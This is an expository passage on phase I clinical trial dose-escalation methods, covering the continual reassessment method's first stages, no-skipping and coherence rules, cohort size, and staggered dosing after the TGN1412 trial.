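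In the table, the choice of first stage appears to make a difference for the few patients treated during the escalation. Some first stages also conflict with the model that follows them. O'Quigley and Shen thought that any reasonable scheme would perform about equally well, which may hold for averages over whole trials, such as how often a design finds the MTD.

### The rViscumin trial

Wheeler and colleagues describe how Paoletti and colleagues used a two-stage design to test rViscumin, a sugar-binding protein, in patients with solid tumours. The target toxicity rate was 20%. The first dose was 10 ng per kilogram of body weight, 1% of the MTD in dogs. The next levels were 20, 40, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 ng per kilogram, followed by steps of 800 ng. One patient received each dose, but if that patient had a moderate reaction short of a DLT, two more would receive the same dose before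 the trial moved to the next level.

The first ten patients, treated at ten rising doses from 10 to 3,200 ng, had neither a DLT nor a moderate reaction. The eleventh received 4,000 ng and developed severe weakness, which counted as a DLT. The investigators chose a skeleton only after this DLT, so they did not have to guess the toxicity of a dose before any patient had received a similar one. The fitted model estimated an 18% DLT rate at 3,200 ng, and patient 12 received that dose.

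Patient 26, at 4,800 ng, had a severe rise in liver enzymes. When the safety committee met to discuss the next dose, it decided that patient 11's weakness had not been a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), because the weakness had gone away the same day. By then, the model had used that DLT in choosing doses for 15 patients. The revised estimate of the DLT risk at 5,600 ng was 21%, and patient 27 received that dose, directly after a patient with a DLT.

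This shows how much a two-stage design can depend on one judgement about one patient. If the doctors had classified the weakness as a lesser reaction from the start, the rule would have put two more patients on 4,000 ng, and the dose would have kept rising if neither had a DLT. The later correction was possible only because patient 26 had just had a DLT. Otherwise the data would have contained no DLTs, and maximum likelihood would again have given no usable estimate.

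The trial ended after 37 patients. By the final count, three had DLTs, one at 4,800 ng and two at 6,400 ng. The team chose 5,600 ng as the MTD, with an estimated DLT rate of 16% and a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 44%. No patient at 5,600 ng had a DLT, so the 16% estimate comes from the fitted dose-toxicity curve and the results at higher and lower doses.

The chosen dose was 560 times the first one and 5.6 times the MTD in dogs. In hindsight the starting dose was far too cautious, but escalating one patient at a time meant that this caution required few extra patients. Starting at 100 ng, a tenth of the MTD in dogs, would have required three fewer patients and three fewer observation periods. Wheeler and colleagues calculate that a 3+3 design would have given at least 36 patients doses below the MTD, almost as many as the whole trial enrolled.

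### Holding the first dose for two cohorts

A more recent trial instead slowed its first step. In *Early Intravenous Beta-Blockade with Esmolol in Adults with Severe Traumatic Brain Injury*, Thomas, Hayes and colleagues (2024) used the CRM to find a safe way of giving esmolol, a drug that slows the heart, within a day of the injury. A DLT occurred if the pressure driving blood through the brain stayed below its minimum for so long that doctors had to stop the infusion. The target DLT rate was only 10%. The lowest of the seven levels was a regimen that ventilated patients with septic shock had tolerated.

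Patients entered in cohorts of three, and the protocol barred any escalation between the first and second cohorts. Six patients therefore received level 1 before anyone received level 2, and none had a DLT. Six patients without a DLT are enough to rule out, with 90% confidence, true rates above 32%, while three would rule out only rates above about 55%. The 32% bound is still far above the 10% target. Ruling out rates above 10% with the same confidence would take 22 patients in a row without a DLT, and the trial had planned for 24 at most.

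Three patients then received level 2 and three received level 3. One patient at level 3 had a DLT after four hours at 58 to 59 mm of mercury, just below the minimum of 60. The next three patients received level 2, and the last received level 3. The team stopped at 16 patients because the trial had exceeded its funded time. The estimated DLT rates were 7% at level 2 and 11% at level 3. The usual rule would make level 3 the MTD because its estimated rate is closer to 10%. But Thomas and colleagues had defined the MTD as a dose with a risk below 10%, so they chose level 2.

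More than a third of the patients spent the trial at the lowest level, but this probably harmed them less than it would have in a cancer trial. The levels set only the starting rate of the infusion and the size of each increase. Doctors raised the rate until the patient's heart had slowed by 15%, so a patient at level 1 could still reach an effective dose, but it would take longer.

### What a low start costs

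Cancer patients in a phase I trial usually have no such second chance, and the further the first dose is below the MTD, the more of them receive doses that are too low. When the mouse figure is accurate, the first dose is a tenth of the MTD, and the traditional increments close that gap in five or six steps. For some drugs the gap is much larger. People clear doxorubicin, an established chemotherapy drug, from the blood far faster than mice do, and Rubinstein and Simon report that its human MTD is five times the mouse figure. A trial that began at a tenth of the mouse figure would need 11 steps to reach the MTD. Before then, 33 patients would receive lower doses in cohorts of three, or 11 with one patient per level, but either way the trial would need 11 observation periods.

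Simon and colleagues used simulations based on 20 completed phase I trials to estimate how many patients were under-treated, meaning that they never had even a moderate reaction. The standard design, with dose steps of 40%, under-treated an average of 23 patients per trial. Treating one patient per level until the first DLT or the second moderate reaction reduced this to about eight, and also raising the dose two steps at a time reduced it to fewer than five. The number of patients with DLTs rose very little.

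Those figures make the single-patient climb look somewhat better than it is. The accelerated designs they come from also let doctors raise a patient's dose in later courses of treatment, so someone who entered at a low level could finish near the MTD. Without this feature, patients who joined early had less chance of an effective dose. The count also relies on the absence of side effects as a sign that the dose was too low, which is reasonable for drugs that kill cells. But some drugs aimed at a specific molecule can work at doses that cause little toxicity, and for those a low start may deprive early patients of much less than the count implies.

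## Limiting the next dose: no skipped levels and no increase after a toxicity

Starting at a low dose and escalating in a fixed sequence protects patients only until the model begins to set the dose. The CRM can then again recommend any level, so trial teams often add rules against skipping levels on the way up and against raising the dose directly after a toxicity. How much the no-skipping rule protects patients depends on how far apart the levels are. The ban on increases after a toxicity is harder to get right because other safeguards can interfere with it.

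### Two forms of the no-skipping rule

The stricter form limits every increase to one level above the dose that the last patient or cohort received, even if the estimate at a higher level is closer to the target. *Precision Dose-Finding Design for Phase I Oncology Trials by Integrating Pharmacology Data* (Lee and Ji, 2025) uses this form and credits it to Goodman and colleagues. Under the looser form, which Wheeler and colleagues describe, the dose may rise by several levels if at least one patient has already received each level in between.

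The difference matters once a trial has moved to a lower dose. Suppose patients have received levels 1 to 4 and the current patient is back at level 2. The strict form allows at most level 3 next. The loose form allows up to level 5, which nobody has taken, because levels 3 and 4 have already been tested. The model will rarely recommend such a jump soon after the toxicity that brought the dose down, but only the strict form rules it out.

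In the homoharringtonine trial, either form of the rule would have given the second cohort 1 mg, instead of the 6 mg the model recommended or the 3 mg the doctors chose. The benefit can also be short-lived, because the rule requires only one more result at each level before the dose can rise, and one result is very little evidence. In the six-level example with the logistic curve, if the first patient has no DLT at level 3, the rule puts the second on level 4 instead of level 5, which lowers the second patient's overall risk of a DLT from 41% to 29%. But if the second patient has no DLT either, the third receives level 5. When the skeleton is correct, this happens in 52% of trials (0.80 × 0.65), and half of patients have a DLT at that dose.

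The no-skipping rule normally applies only to increases. A drop of several levels gives the next patient a dose assumed to be less toxic, so the worst likely outcome is a dose too low to help. Limiting decreases in the same way would keep patients on doses that appear too high given the data. However, if the model overreacts to a single DLT and the dose drops several levels, the strict form of the rule makes the trial climb back one level at a time. Some designs for drug combinations restrict both directions. Park and Liu (2020), in *On the coherence of model-based dose-finding designs for drug combination trials*, allow moves only to neighbouring combinations, up or down.

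### A level can be any size

The no-skipping rule limits escalation to one level at a time, but the size of that step depends on the doses the designer chose. James, Symeonides and colleagues (2016), in *Continual reassessment method for dose escalation clinical trials in oncology*, studied a prostate cancer drug, AZD3514, whose daily dose doubled at every level they analysed. Jia, Ivanova and Lee (2017), in *Selection of the initial design for the Two-Stage Continual Reassessment Method*, describe a bladder cancer trial in which one step added another drug.

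| Trial | Dose levels | Increase at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Homoharringtonine | 0.5, 1, 3, 5, 6 mg | 100%, 200%, 67%, 20% |
| Simulated drug of Lee and Ji | 15, 30, 60, 90, 120 | 100%, 100%, 50%, 33% |
| AZD3514 | 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 mg a day | 100% each time |
| Bladder cancer combination | Cabazitaxel 2.5 then 5 mg; then 5 mg with cisplatin 66, 80, 100 mg | 100%, new drug, 21%, 25% |

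Under the rule, the 20% step from 5 to 6 mg of homoharringtonine and the tripling from 1 to 3 mg each count as one level. The rule would even have allowed a jump from 0.5 to 6 mg if the team had listed no levels in between. The levels had a clearer purpose in the bladder trial, where the investigators expected the MTD to include all three drugs (every patient also received gemcitabine) but wanted at least one patient on each two-drug level before anyone received cisplatin.

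A percentage cap directly limits the size of each dose increase. Going from 0.5 to 6 mg takes at least four increases with a 100% cap, seven with a 50% cap and twelve with a 25% cap, each with its own observation period. Caps work better when the team can choose any dose than when it must use a fixed list. With the homoharringtonine levels, a 100% cap would have blocked the step from 1 to 3 mg, so the trial could never have gone above 1 mg.

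Even then, the percentage increase in dose is a poor guide to the added risk, because dose-toxicity curves are flat at the bottom and steep in the middle. In a brain cancer trial of 9-aminocamptothecin (9-AC), the final fitted curve implies that raising the dose by 48%, from 850 to 1,260 micrograms, adds less than two percentage points to the DLT rate. On the same curve, raising it by 5%, from 1,776 to 1,865 micrograms, adds 14 points.

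### An assumed toxic dose as a ceiling

In the 9-AC trial, Piantadosi, Fisher and Grossman limited dose jumps in another way. They entered a guess about a highly toxic dose into the model as if it were data (*Practical implementation of a modified continual reassessment method for dose-finding trials*, 1998). The patients had newly diagnosed glioblastoma and were taking anticonvulsants, which speed up the breakdown of many drugs. They had no serious side effects at 850 micrograms per square metre a day, supposedly the MTD, so the doctors began to raise the dose.

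The trial had no list of levels. The model was a logistic curve with two parameters:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(d − d50)))

Here d is the dose, d50 is the dose at which half of patients have a DLT, and b is the steepness of the curve. To choose the first dose, the team set the risk at 850 micrograms to 13%, the upper 95% confidence limit after no DLTs in 22 patients, and guessed that d50 was 1,600 micrograms. With these values, the dose with a 30% risk was 1,260 micrograms. For later steps, the team added ten imaginary patients at a high dose, nine of whom had a DLT. The later doses correspond to a target DLT risk of one third.

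| Dose given (micrograms) | Patients with a DLT | Dose of the imaginary patients | Next dose from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 (earlier patients) | 0 of 22 | – | 1,260 |
| 1,260 | 0 of 4 | 2,000 | 1,865 |
| 1,865 | 2 of 3 | 2,250 | 1,740 |
| 1,740 | 1 of 3 | 2,250 | 1,776 |

No real patient had experienced a DLT when the team chose the second dose, so the best fit to the real data alone would have put the risk at zero at every dose. Adding the imaginary patients made the fitted risk 90% at 2,000 micrograms, so the target dose had to be lower than that.

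How far below was close to arbitrary, because the data did not determine the curve's steepness. Under a flatter curve with its target at 1,711, the same results are 97% as probable as under the published curve. The ceiling also depended on a guess about where to place the imaginary patients. If the team had placed them at 2,250 from the start, the same steepness would have given a second dose of about 2,110, a 68% increase instead of 48%.

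Two of the three patients at 1,865 had DLTs, and the model lowered the dose by 7%. In the same refit, the team moved the imaginary patients from 2,000 to 2,250 because the investigators had changed their view of high doses after the results at 1,260. The move had little effect, though it looks odd right after two toxicities. Without it, the next dose would have been about 1,750 instead of 1,740. The trial stopped when the estimate changed by less than 10%, and the team recommended 1,776.

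Piantadosi and colleagues call the assumed toxic dose a "convenient device" for limiting jumps and add that an explicit limit would also work. They report that no patient received a dangerously high dose, and 1,865 is only 5% above the dose they finally chose. On the final curve, though, the risk of a DLT at that dose is 47%. A 25% cap would have held the second dose to 1,575 and would have required at least one more cohort.

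In a worked comparison, a traditional trial with 15% dose steps would have needed at least 18 patients instead of 11 and would have gone up to 2,011 micrograms before coming back down. Small steps do not prevent overshoot if the rule is to keep raising the dose until a toxicity occurs.

### AZD3514 with skipping allowed

The AZD3514 study comes closest to testing whether teams need the no-skipping rule. James and colleagues used results from a completed trial to work out what several designs would have done. The original trial had no DLTs below the highest dose, but nausea and vomiting had made high doses intolerable, so the analysts counted moderate or worse cases of either as DLTs. By that measure, none of the six patients at either of the two lowest levels had a DLT, compared with one of six at level 3, three of six at level 4 and all four at level 5. With a limit of 33%, level 3 was the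 MTD.

Each CRM run assigned two patients to each level until the first DLT and then followed the model's recommendations, with skipping allowed. The analysts tried six skeletons, from cautious to aggressive, and the model never recommended a move of more than one level.

This is weak evidence against the rule. During the first stage the dose could rise only one level at a time, and the first DLT came in the fifth patient, at level 3. When the model took over, only two higher levels remained. The data already contained a DLT, so the model could not extrapolate far from DLT-free results at a low dose. A first stage that lasts until the first DLT therefore gives much of the protection of a no-skipping rule, as long as the first DLT does not come very early.

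The choice of skeleton mattered more. All six runs found the MTD, with 10 to 15 patients compared with 18 for the 3+3 design. But the number of patients treated above the MTD was zero with an S-shaped skeleton, two with the conservative one, five with each of the other four, and six with the 3+3 design. These counts describe a single possible trial, because every design was tested on the same patients in the same order.

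### No increase directly after a toxicity

The no-skipping rule limits the size of an increase but not its timing. Faries added a limit on timing in 1994. Wheeler and colleagues explain that, if the last patient had a DLT, the next could not receive a higher dose, whatever the model recommended. Cheung (2005), in *Coherence principles in dose-finding studies*, made this a formal property, called coherence, and added its mirror image. Let xᵢ be the dose of patient i, and let Yᵢ be 1 if that patient has a DLT and 0 otherwise. A design is coherent if, for every patient,

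P(xᵢ₊₁ > xᵢ | Yᵢ = 1) = 0 and P(xᵢ₊₁ < xᵢ | Yᵢ = 0) = 0

The dose never rises directly after a DLT and never falls directly after a patient without one. It may always stay the same.

For cohorts, *Stochastic Approximation and Modern Model-Based Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (Cheung, 2010) replaces the single outcome with the share of patients in the last cohort who had a DLT. The dose may not rise if that share is at or above the target, and may not fall if it is at or below the target. One DLT among three patients (33%) therefore blocks an increase when the target is 25% but not when it is 35%.

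Cheung proved that the Bayesian CRM already has this property if the model chooses every dose, including the first. For example, in the power curve, the DLT rate at each level is its skeleton value raised to the power a. A DLT gives more weight to small values of a, so the posterior mean falls and the estimated risk rises at every level. The current dose had the estimated risk closest to the target before this rise, so afterwards the closest level can only be the same or lower. After a patient without a DLT, the estimated risk falls at every level, so the closest level can only be the same or higher.

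The proof assumes that the patient received the dose the model recommended. If a safety rule kept the patient at a lower dose, a DLT may lower the model's recommendation but still leave it above the dose the patient received.

This happened in the homoharringtonine trial. The DLT at 3 mg lowered the model's recommendation from 6 mg to 5 mg, but the patients' dose still rose from 3 mg to 5 mg, directly after a cohort whose DLT rate had reached the 33% target. Group coherence would have kept the next three patients at 3 mg. The trial finally chose 5 mg, so the restriction would have given three more people too little of the drug, though the doctors could not have known that at the time.

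A no-skipping rule can still allow an increase right after a toxicity. Suppose the second cohort had received 1 mg and one of its three patients had experienced a DLT. The posterior mean of a would then have been 0.88, with estimated DLT rates of 17% at 1 mg, 24% at 3 mg and 44% at 5 mg. Because the rate at 3 mg is the closest to the 33% target, the model would have recommended tripling the dose. The no-skipping rule would have allowed this because 3 mg is the next level.

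Starting at a low dose can be enough to break coherence. Park and Liu point out that Cheung's result assumes the trial starts at the prior MTD. For example, a trial might use the power curve with skeleton values of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 at the lowest three levels and a target of 20%, but start at level 1. If the prior for a is a gamma distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.32, a DLT in the first patient lowers the mean only to 0.77. The estimates become 10%, 17% and 29%, so the second patient goes up to level 2. With the much wider exponential prior, the estimate at level 1 rises to 47% and the second patient stays there. A team that trusts its skeleton more is therefore more likely to increase the dose after a toxicity.

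Modifications to designs other than the CRM can also destroy coherence. Escalation with overdose control, a related design, limits the estimated probability that the next dose exceeds the MTD. Some versions relax this limit as the trial goes on, and Wheeler (2016) showed in *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials using the escalation with overdose control* that relaxing it regardless of outcomes can raise the dose after a DLT. Simulations in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach* suggest that such increases are rare. When the design could choose any dose, they averaged 3.5 mg per square metre. With fixed dose levels they were even rarer, but each was 50 mg per square metre.

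### When the first stage is too slow

Two-stage designs need particular care because they deliberately hold patients below the model's choice. Suppose a trial uses the power curve and maximum likelihood, with a target of 25% and four levels whose skeleton is 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.35. The protocol calls for six patients at level 1 before any increase. The first five have no DLT and the sixth has one.

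All the data come from level 1, so the best fit matches the observed rate there exactly:

0.05^a = 1/6, which gives a = ln 6 / ln 20 = 0.598

The estimated rate at level 2 is then 0.10^0.598, or 0.25. The estimate at level 1 is 0.17, so level 2 is closer to the target, and patient 7 receives a higher dose directly after a DLT. Patient 7 would also have received level 2 if patient 6 had not had a DLT, so the toxicity did not change the next dose.

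The result is stranger under a more cautious protocol. If the first stage calls for nine patients at level 1, a trial without any DLT reaches level 2 with patient 10. But a DLT in patient 6 ends the first stage early, and the model then assigns patient 7 to level 2, so the dose increases three patients sooner than it would have without the toxicity.

In this example, the underlying problem is that the first stage keeps patients at a low dose long after the model alone would have raised it. Forbidding the increase, as Faries did, does not fix this. Patient 7 stays at level 1, but if that patient has no DLT, the estimates become 0.14 and 0.22 and patient 8 gets a higher dose, still two patients earlier than in a trial with no toxicity. Cheung accepts such restrictions as common practice and the simplest option for complex designs, but warns that they can create an incompatibility and need careful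 checking.

### Checking a first stage for clashes

A team can find these clashes before the trial starts. A complete check would cover every possible sequence of outcomes, about 8.4 million (2²³) for 24 patients. For a two-stage design, it is usually enough to check the handover to the model after the first DLT. From then on, the model sets the doses, so the argument for coherence applies again unless another rule intervenes.

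The statistician therefore assumes that the first DLT occurs in the last patient whom the first stage would treat at a given level. This is the worst case for that level, because each earlier patient without a DLT makes the drug look safer. The statistician then fits the model, checks whether the level closest to the target is higher than the current one, and repeats this for every level except the top. The table shows the results for the same skeleton and target, with three patients per level.

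| Level of the first DLT | Estimate at that level | Estimate one level up | Next dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 43% | Level 1 |
| 2 | 19% | 32% | Level 2 |
| 3 | 17% | 32% | Level 4 |

The first two levels pass, but at level 3 the dose would rise after one DLT among three patients, which is incoherent. Escalating faster, with two patients per level, is coherent: after a DLT at level 3, the estimated DLT risk is 24% at that level and 39% at level 4, so the dose stays at level 3.

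Jia and colleagues built a search on this principle. It starts with one patient per level, which always gives a coherent design, and adds patients one at a time until the next addition would make the design incoherent. For five levels, a target of 25% and a skeleton of 0.08, 0.16, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.46, the slowest coherent first stage has two patients at each of the lowest four levels. If the second patient at level 4 has the first DLT, the estimated DLT rates are 21% at level 4 and 31% at level 5, and the dose stays at level 4. Adding a third patient at level 4 would make the design incoherent, because if that patient had the first DLT, the estimates would be 18% and 28%, and the dose would rise to level 5 right after a DLT.

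Clashes are more likely when the target is high or the list of levels is long. For targets of 25% and 33%, the search usually allowed only one or two patients per level. R Documentation's *Coherence of two-stage CRM* describes a function that runs the check automatically and gives an example with six levels and three patients at each of the first five. This design is coherent at a target of 20% but incoherent at 30%, so a cautious first stage that passes in one trial can fail in another only because the doctors accept more toxicity.

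Another remedy is to spread the skeleton values further apart, so that the next level looks more dangerous. For the bladder cancer trial, Jia and colleagues found that a steeper skeleton made three patients per level coherent. This version chose the correct dose in an average of 52.0% of simulated 24-patient trials, compared with 54.8% for the first stage and skeleton from their search. It did much worse when the highest level was the MTD, choosing it in 51% of trials instead of 69%, because slow climbing and a steep skeleton both make a high level harder to reach.

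### Whether the last patient should decide

Not everyone agrees that an increase after a DLT is a mistake. In the six-patient example, 17% of patients at level 1 had a DLT and the target was 25%. A doctor who looks at all six might reasonably conclude the dose is too low. The order of the outcomes gives no information about the drug, and the DLT rate at level 1 would be the same if the DLT had occurred in the first patient.

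*Bayesian Decision-optimal Interval Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials* (2013) introduced *long-memory coherence*, which follows this reasoning. It forbids an increase only if the DLT rate among all patients at the current dose is above the target, and a decrease only if that rate is below it. The paper's design meets this condition but not Cheung's. Lee and Ji cite Cheung for their coherence rule, but their rule counts all patients at the current dose, so it would allow an increase after the sixth patient's DLT.

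In *Coherence principles in interval-based dose finding*, Wages, Iasonos and colleagues apply the original standard to such designs and show that two popular ones, the Bayesian optimal interval and Keyboard methods, fail it. Whether this counts against them depends on the purpose of coherence. Cheung presents it as an ethical principle and grants that a coherent design may not estimate efficiently. The ethical case seems strongest for the first few patients, when one DLT is a large part of what is known about the drug. It is weaker when the DLT follows five patients without one at the same dose, though many doctors would still find it hard to explain to the seventh patient why the dose was increased.

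Both versions of coherence also allow a problem seen in the AZD3514 data. With four of the six skeletons, the model assigned a fifth patient to level 4 after two of the first four patients at that level had DLTs. With the skeleton modelled on the 1990 paper, the dose stayed at level 4 after the second DLT, which coherence always permits. With the aggressive skeleton, the dose dropped to level 3, where the next patient had no DLT, and then returned to level 4. Both versions of coherence allowed this return because the last patient had no DLT and the DLT rate at level 3 was 20%. The return didn't skip a level either. The fifth patient at level 4 had a DLT in both runs.

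## Treating patients in groups instead of one at a time

Cohort size determines how many results the team has when it chooses the next dose. The original CRM refits the curve after every patient, but many later versions refit it after every three. Rubinstein and Simon give two reasons for the change. Patients usually join phase I trials quickly, which makes waiting for each outcome impractical. More importantly, the designers wanted more toxicity data between updates.

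### What a cohort without a DLT rules out

Suppose half of patients would have a DLT at a certain dose. If the team treats one patient at that dose, it has a 50% chance of seeing no DLT and moving to a higher dose. With two patients, the chance that neither has a DLT is 25%, and with three it is 12.5%.

The same reasoning gives a general bound. If the true DLT rate is p and the patients' outcomes are independent, the probability that n patients all avoid a DLT is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 10% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the result leaves open at 90% confidence:

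(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.10, so p = 1 − 0.10^(1/n)

If none of n patients has a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), the one-sided 90% upper confidence bound on the DLT rate is 1 − 0.10^(1/n). At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no DLTs in n patients would be below 10%. For three patients, the bound is 53.6%, which Rubinstein and Simon round to 55%.

| Patients, none with a DLT | Chance of this if the true rate is 50% | Chance if the true rate is 20% | Upper bound, 90% confidence | Upper bound, 95% confidence |
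|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 2 | 25% | 64% | 68% | 78% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 51% | 54% | 63% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 26% | 32% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 21% | 26% |

When n is large, the bound is close to 2.3/n at 90% confidence and 3/n at 95%, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. Statisticians call the 95% version the rule of three. It is useless for a single cohort of three patients, because it gives a bound of 100%.

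Like the 3+3 design, a CRM with cohorts of three therefore has little evidence at each step to distinguish an acceptable dose from one that is somewhat too toxic. The CRM's estimates can hide this because they also draw on the prior and the assumed curve. In the homoharringtonine trial, after three patients had no DLT, the model estimated a 0.1% DLT rate at 0.5 mg. Those three results alone could not have ruled out a rate of 50%.

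### Fewer waits

Cohorts also save time, because a trial of N patients in cohorts of c needs only N/c observation periods. Thall, Lee and colleagues (1999) examined this saving in *Accrual Strategies for Phase I Trials with Delayed Patient Outcome*, using a leukaemia trial of gemcitabine and cyclophosphamide in which doctors needed five weeks to treat and assess each patient. For 30 patients, the observation periods add up to 150 weeks if patients are treated one at a time, 75 in pairs and 50 in threes. Most of the saving comes from the move to pairs, as it did in the paper's simulations.

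Meanwhile, new patients arrive at about 1.15 a week in that hospital. The simulations assumed that a fifth of them needed treatment immediately and that only half of the others could wait more than two weeks. Anyone who could not wait received standard therapy outside the trial. So treating patients one at a time also turns more people away from the trial. Here too, the largest improvement came from treating two at a time instead of one.

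The team can sometimes stop waiting early because the remaining outcomes cannot change the next dose. In the six-level example used earlier, if the first two patients at level 3 both have DLTs, the model will recommend level 1 whatever happens to the third, so the team can open the next cohort immediately. Thall and colleagues call this the "look-ahead" option and advise using it in every trial that waits for outcomes. It saves the most time with cohorts of one. They gave the rule against skipping levels priority over this option, so a team cannot use it to jump over an untested dose.

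### The simulations of Goodman, Zahurak and Piantadosi

The best-known case for cohorts is *Some practical improvements in the continual reassessment method for phase I studies* (1995), by Goodman, Zahurak and Piantadosi. They simulated CRM trials that assigned more than one patient at a time to each dose and limited each dose increase to one level. These changes cut trial duration by 50 to 67% and toxicity incidence by 20 to 35% compared with the original CRM, with little loss of accuracy in finding the MTD.

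The figures for duration are what you would expect from the cohort sizes alone, since cohorts of two halve the number of observation periods and cohorts of three cut it by two thirds. They don't show how the modified CRM compares with the 3+3 design, which already treats patients in threes. The toxicity figure is presumably a relative reduction, because few trials have enough DLTs for the rate to fall by 35 percentage points. If 30% of patients had DLTs under the original method, about 20% to 24% would have them under the modified version.

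Cohorts, the step limit and a low starting dose could each have contributed to those toxicity results, since Rubinstein and Simon describe all three as part of the same approach. A calculation with the six-level example gives some idea of how cohorts and the step limit work together. It uses the logistic curve, a target of 20% and a start at level 3, and assumes that the skeleton is exactly right. The table shows the DLT risk for each patient who receives the second dose of the trial.

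| | No limit on increases | One level at a time |
|---|---|---|
| One patient at the first dose | 41% | 29% |
| Three patients at the first dose | 40% | 22% |

Without a step limit, the larger cohort barely helps. Three patients without a DLT at level 3 are stronger evidence than one, so the posterior mean of a rises to 1.93 instead of 1.555. The estimated DLT rate is then 6% at level 5 and 24% at level 6, and the next cohort goes to level 6 instead of level 5. At level 6, 70% of patients actually have a DLT. The larger cohort makes an increase less likely (51% instead of 80%), but the increase is bigger when it happens and exposes three patients instead of one.

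With the step limit in place, the dose rises only to level 4 after three patients without a DLT. If one of the three has a DLT, the dose drops to level 2, whereas a DLT in a patient treated alone would drop it to level 1. Treating patients in cohorts therefore also makes an excessive dose reduction after one DLT less likely. In this example, the step limit accounts for most of the reduction in risk, though a different curve or starting dose would change its share.

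### The case for one patient at a time

Wheeler and colleagues accept that cohorts shorten a trial and that a CRM using them can still outperform the 3+3 design. But they say a cohort size of one gives better operating characteristics (average behaviour over many simulated trials). When patients are treated one at a time, each outcome influences the next dose, whereas in a cohort of three, the second and third patients receive a dose chosen without the first patient's result.

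The drawback is clearest when the first dose is too high. If half of patients have a DLT at the starting dose, a cohort of three will have 1.5 DLTs on average before the team reconsiders the dose. If the team treated the first patient alone, there would be a 50% chance of a DLT, which would lower the dose for the second patient.

Thall and colleagues tested cohorts of one, two and three under the same no-skipping rule and starting dose, so their comparison isolates the effect of cohort size. The trial had seven dose levels, started at level 3 and had a target of 40%, which is high because this leukaemia kills within months if treatment fails. They ran 1,000 simulated trials for each case. The table shows how often the trials selected the correct dose, first with 30 patients and no time limit, then with up to 30 patients and a limit of 35 weeks.

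| True MTD | 30 patients: cohorts of 1 / 2 / 3 | 35 weeks: cohorts of 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 70% / 70% / 68% | 50% / 53% / 58% |
| Level 3 | 58% / 63% / 59% | 34% / 47% / 49% |
| Level 5 | 55% / 58% / 54% | 30% / 42% / 45% |
| Level 7 | 69% / 62% / 57% | 44% / 48% / 45% |

With 30 patients, most of the differences are small enough to be chance variation between simulations. The difference was clearly larger when the MTD was the top level, where treating patients in cohorts of three identified the MTD 12 percentage points less often than treating them one at a time. Getting from level 3 to level 7 takes at least four increases under the no-skipping rule. Those increases require at least four patients when treated one at a time but 12 in cohorts of three, which leaves fewer patients for doses near the MTD.

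The ranking changes when a trial is limited by time rather than by the number of patients. In 35 weeks, a trial that treated patients one at a time reached only 7 to 11 people on average, compared with 18 to 21 in cohorts of three, and was less accurate as a result. Updating after each patient is therefore an advantage only if the team can wait. A sponsor with money for 30 patients and no deadline loses little by treating them one at a time, but few trials are in that position.

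Larger cohorts also reduced toxicity in these simulations when the MTD was one of the higher doses on the list, because patients stayed at low doses for longer. This makes the reduction less attractive, since the trials were also worst at finding the MTD in this scenario. The result also suggests some caution about attributing the toxicity reduction in the 1995 study to cohorts.

Another way to save time is to keep the cohort size at one but treat each new patient on arrival, at the dose the model recommends from the outcomes available so far. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher had discussed this option in 1990, and it is reasonable in that a Bayesian model can be updated at any moment. Thall and colleagues found that it ended trials fastest and turned no patients away. But with three arrivals a week, 15 patients would enter during one five-week observation period, so the model was choosing doses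 with most of the recent outcomes missing. Its accuracy fell to 33% when the MTD was level 7. When the MTD was level 1, and the trial had therefore started too high, patients had much more toxicity than in trials that waited for outcomes.

### Why patients in the same cohort should not start together

The usual description of a cohort doesn't specify whether its members receive the drug at the same time. Regulators took up this question because of two trials in healthy volunteers. Neither trial used the CRM, but both are relevant to any design that treats people in groups.

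The first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells called T cells, began in London on 13 March 2006. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the first cohort had eight volunteers, six to receive the drug and two a placebo. The first infusion of the drug began at 08:00 and the sixth at 09:00. Symptoms started one to two hours after an infusion, so the first volunteer's reaction came too late to protect the others. By midnight all six were in hospital and needed intensive care. The BMJ's *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested* records that all six had multiorgan failure.

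The trial had four planned dose levels, from 0.1 to 5 mg per kilogram of body weight, and the protocol required at least 14 days of observation and a safety board's approval before each increase. These safeguards between doses did not help because the harm occurred at the first dose, and the protocol left only minutes between volunteers. A two-hour gap after the first infusion would probably have spared the other five volunteers.

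Dosing a single volunteer first would very likely have revealed the danger here, although one person is normally weak evidence about a DLT rate. The method used to bound the rate after zero events also works when everyone reacts. If the true rate is p, the probability that all six volunteers react is p⁶, which equals 10% when p = 0.68. The data therefore rule out any rate below 68% at 90% confidence. Even at that lowest rate, the first volunteer would have reacted at least two times in three.

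The Royal Statistical Society recommended that genuine first-in-human trials never treat volunteers simultaneously, and that each protocol state and justify a "proper interval" between them. Given how the drug behaves in the body, the interval should be long enough for problems to emerge. The protocol should also say when investigators will receive laboratory results. In the TGN1412 trial, blood was to be taken one and four hours after dosing and sent to an outside laboratory to be tested for inflammatory signals, so the doctors treating the volunteers did not immediately have the results.

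Choosing groups carefully can limit the delay. The working party compared two ways of giving six people the drug and six a placebo. Treating all 12 separately in random order takes 11 intervals, because two people on the drug may come one after the other. Treating them in six pairs, with one person in each pair on the drug, takes five. If the interval is one day, pairing saves six days in a trial that already planned to wait 14 days between doses. The British government's inquiry reached a similar position. Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* reported that the inquiry wanted one person to receive the first dose in trials of this kind, with enough time for adverse reactions to develop before anyone else was treated.

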